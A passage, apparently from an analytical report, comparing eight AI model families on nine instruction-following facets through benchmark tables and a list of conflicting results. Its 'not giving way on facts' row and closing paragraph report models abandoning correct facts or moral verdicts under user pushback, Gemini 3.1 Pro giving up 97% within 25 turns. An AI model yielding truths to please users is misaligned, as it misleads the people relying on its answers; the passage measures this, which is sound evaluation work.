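The output limit and the missing tags probably made DeepSeek look much worse than it is, but GPT-5.5 may still be better at the puzzles. Rerunning both models with a generous limit and no tags would show how much of the gap is real.

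### Nine facets across eight families

The next table gives one published result per facet for a strong model from each family. All figures are percentages, higher is better, and a dash marks a missing result. An asterisk means another test of the same facet ranks the models in a conflicting order.

| Facet (test) | OpenAI | Claude | Gemini | Grok | DeepSeek | Qwen | Kimi | Llama |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
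| Format, length and wording (IFBench)* | 75.9 | 58.6 | 78.0 | 82.9 | – | – | – | – |
| Many constraints (Constraint Saturation Evaluation)* | 64.2 | 49.6 | 39.4 | 11.3 | 22.4 | 12.6 | 7.2 | 15.0 |
| Judged requirements (AdvancedIF)* | 77.9 | 63.8 | 74.7 | – | – | – | – | – |
| Persistence (EvolIF)* | 66.4 | – | 60.8 | 46.0 | 44.4 | – | 48.4 | 39.4 |
| Consistency (IFEval++) | 78.4 | – | 71.9 | – | 63.4 | 63.2 | 63.0 | 71.0 |
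| Setting habits aside (Inverse IFEval)* | 75.7 | 67.2 | 70.6 | – | 50.0 | 54.2 | 46.4 | – |
| Developer over user (IH-Benchmark) | 98.3 | 97.5 | – | 92.7 | 71.1 | 60.4 | 79.8 | – |
| Following a procedure (agent skills) | 79.9 | 88.0 | 81.6 | – | 77.5 | 57.3 | 60.1 | – |
| Not giving way on facts (SPINE)* | 36 | 27 | 3 | – | 9 | – | – | – |

These are the conflicts:

| Facet | Conflicting result |
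|---|---|
| Format, length and wording | Claude's average beat OpenAI's and Google's on 20 short prompts |
| Many constraints | Kimi came first and DeepSeek second on LIFT-Bench |
| Judged requirements | Claude beat Gemini on the rubric tasks in *ComplexIF*, which a Claude model wrote |
| Persistence | Gemini came last of seven models in Zhu and Yuan's test |
| Setting habits aside | Claude Opus 4.6 resisted contrary examples better than GPT-5.2, with reasoning off |
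| Not giving way | GPT-5 mini changed its moral verdicts more often than Claude Sonnet 5 when the user stated the opposite view |

An OpenAI model leads seven of the nine rows, as we would expect if the facets shared an underlying ability. OpenAI's size and spending, or the choice of tests, could also explain the pattern. OpenAI would lose several of those leads if we used the conflicting results instead.

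Each column combines scores from different models in a family. Claude's entries run from Claude 4 Opus to Claude Sonnet 5, and OpenAI's include o3 as well as several versions of GPT. Grok's excellent score on wording constraints comes from Grok 4.20, while its poor score on combining many of them comes from Grok 4.1, so the contrast may reflect progress between versions more than a difference between facets.

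Comparing facets within a single model version is more informative. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 77.1% on IFBench, well ahead of every Claude model listed there, but it gave up 97% of the facts it was defending within 25 turns, more than Claude Sonnet 5 did. So skill at formatting and firmness can differ within a large model too, as it did in Jeong's small ones.
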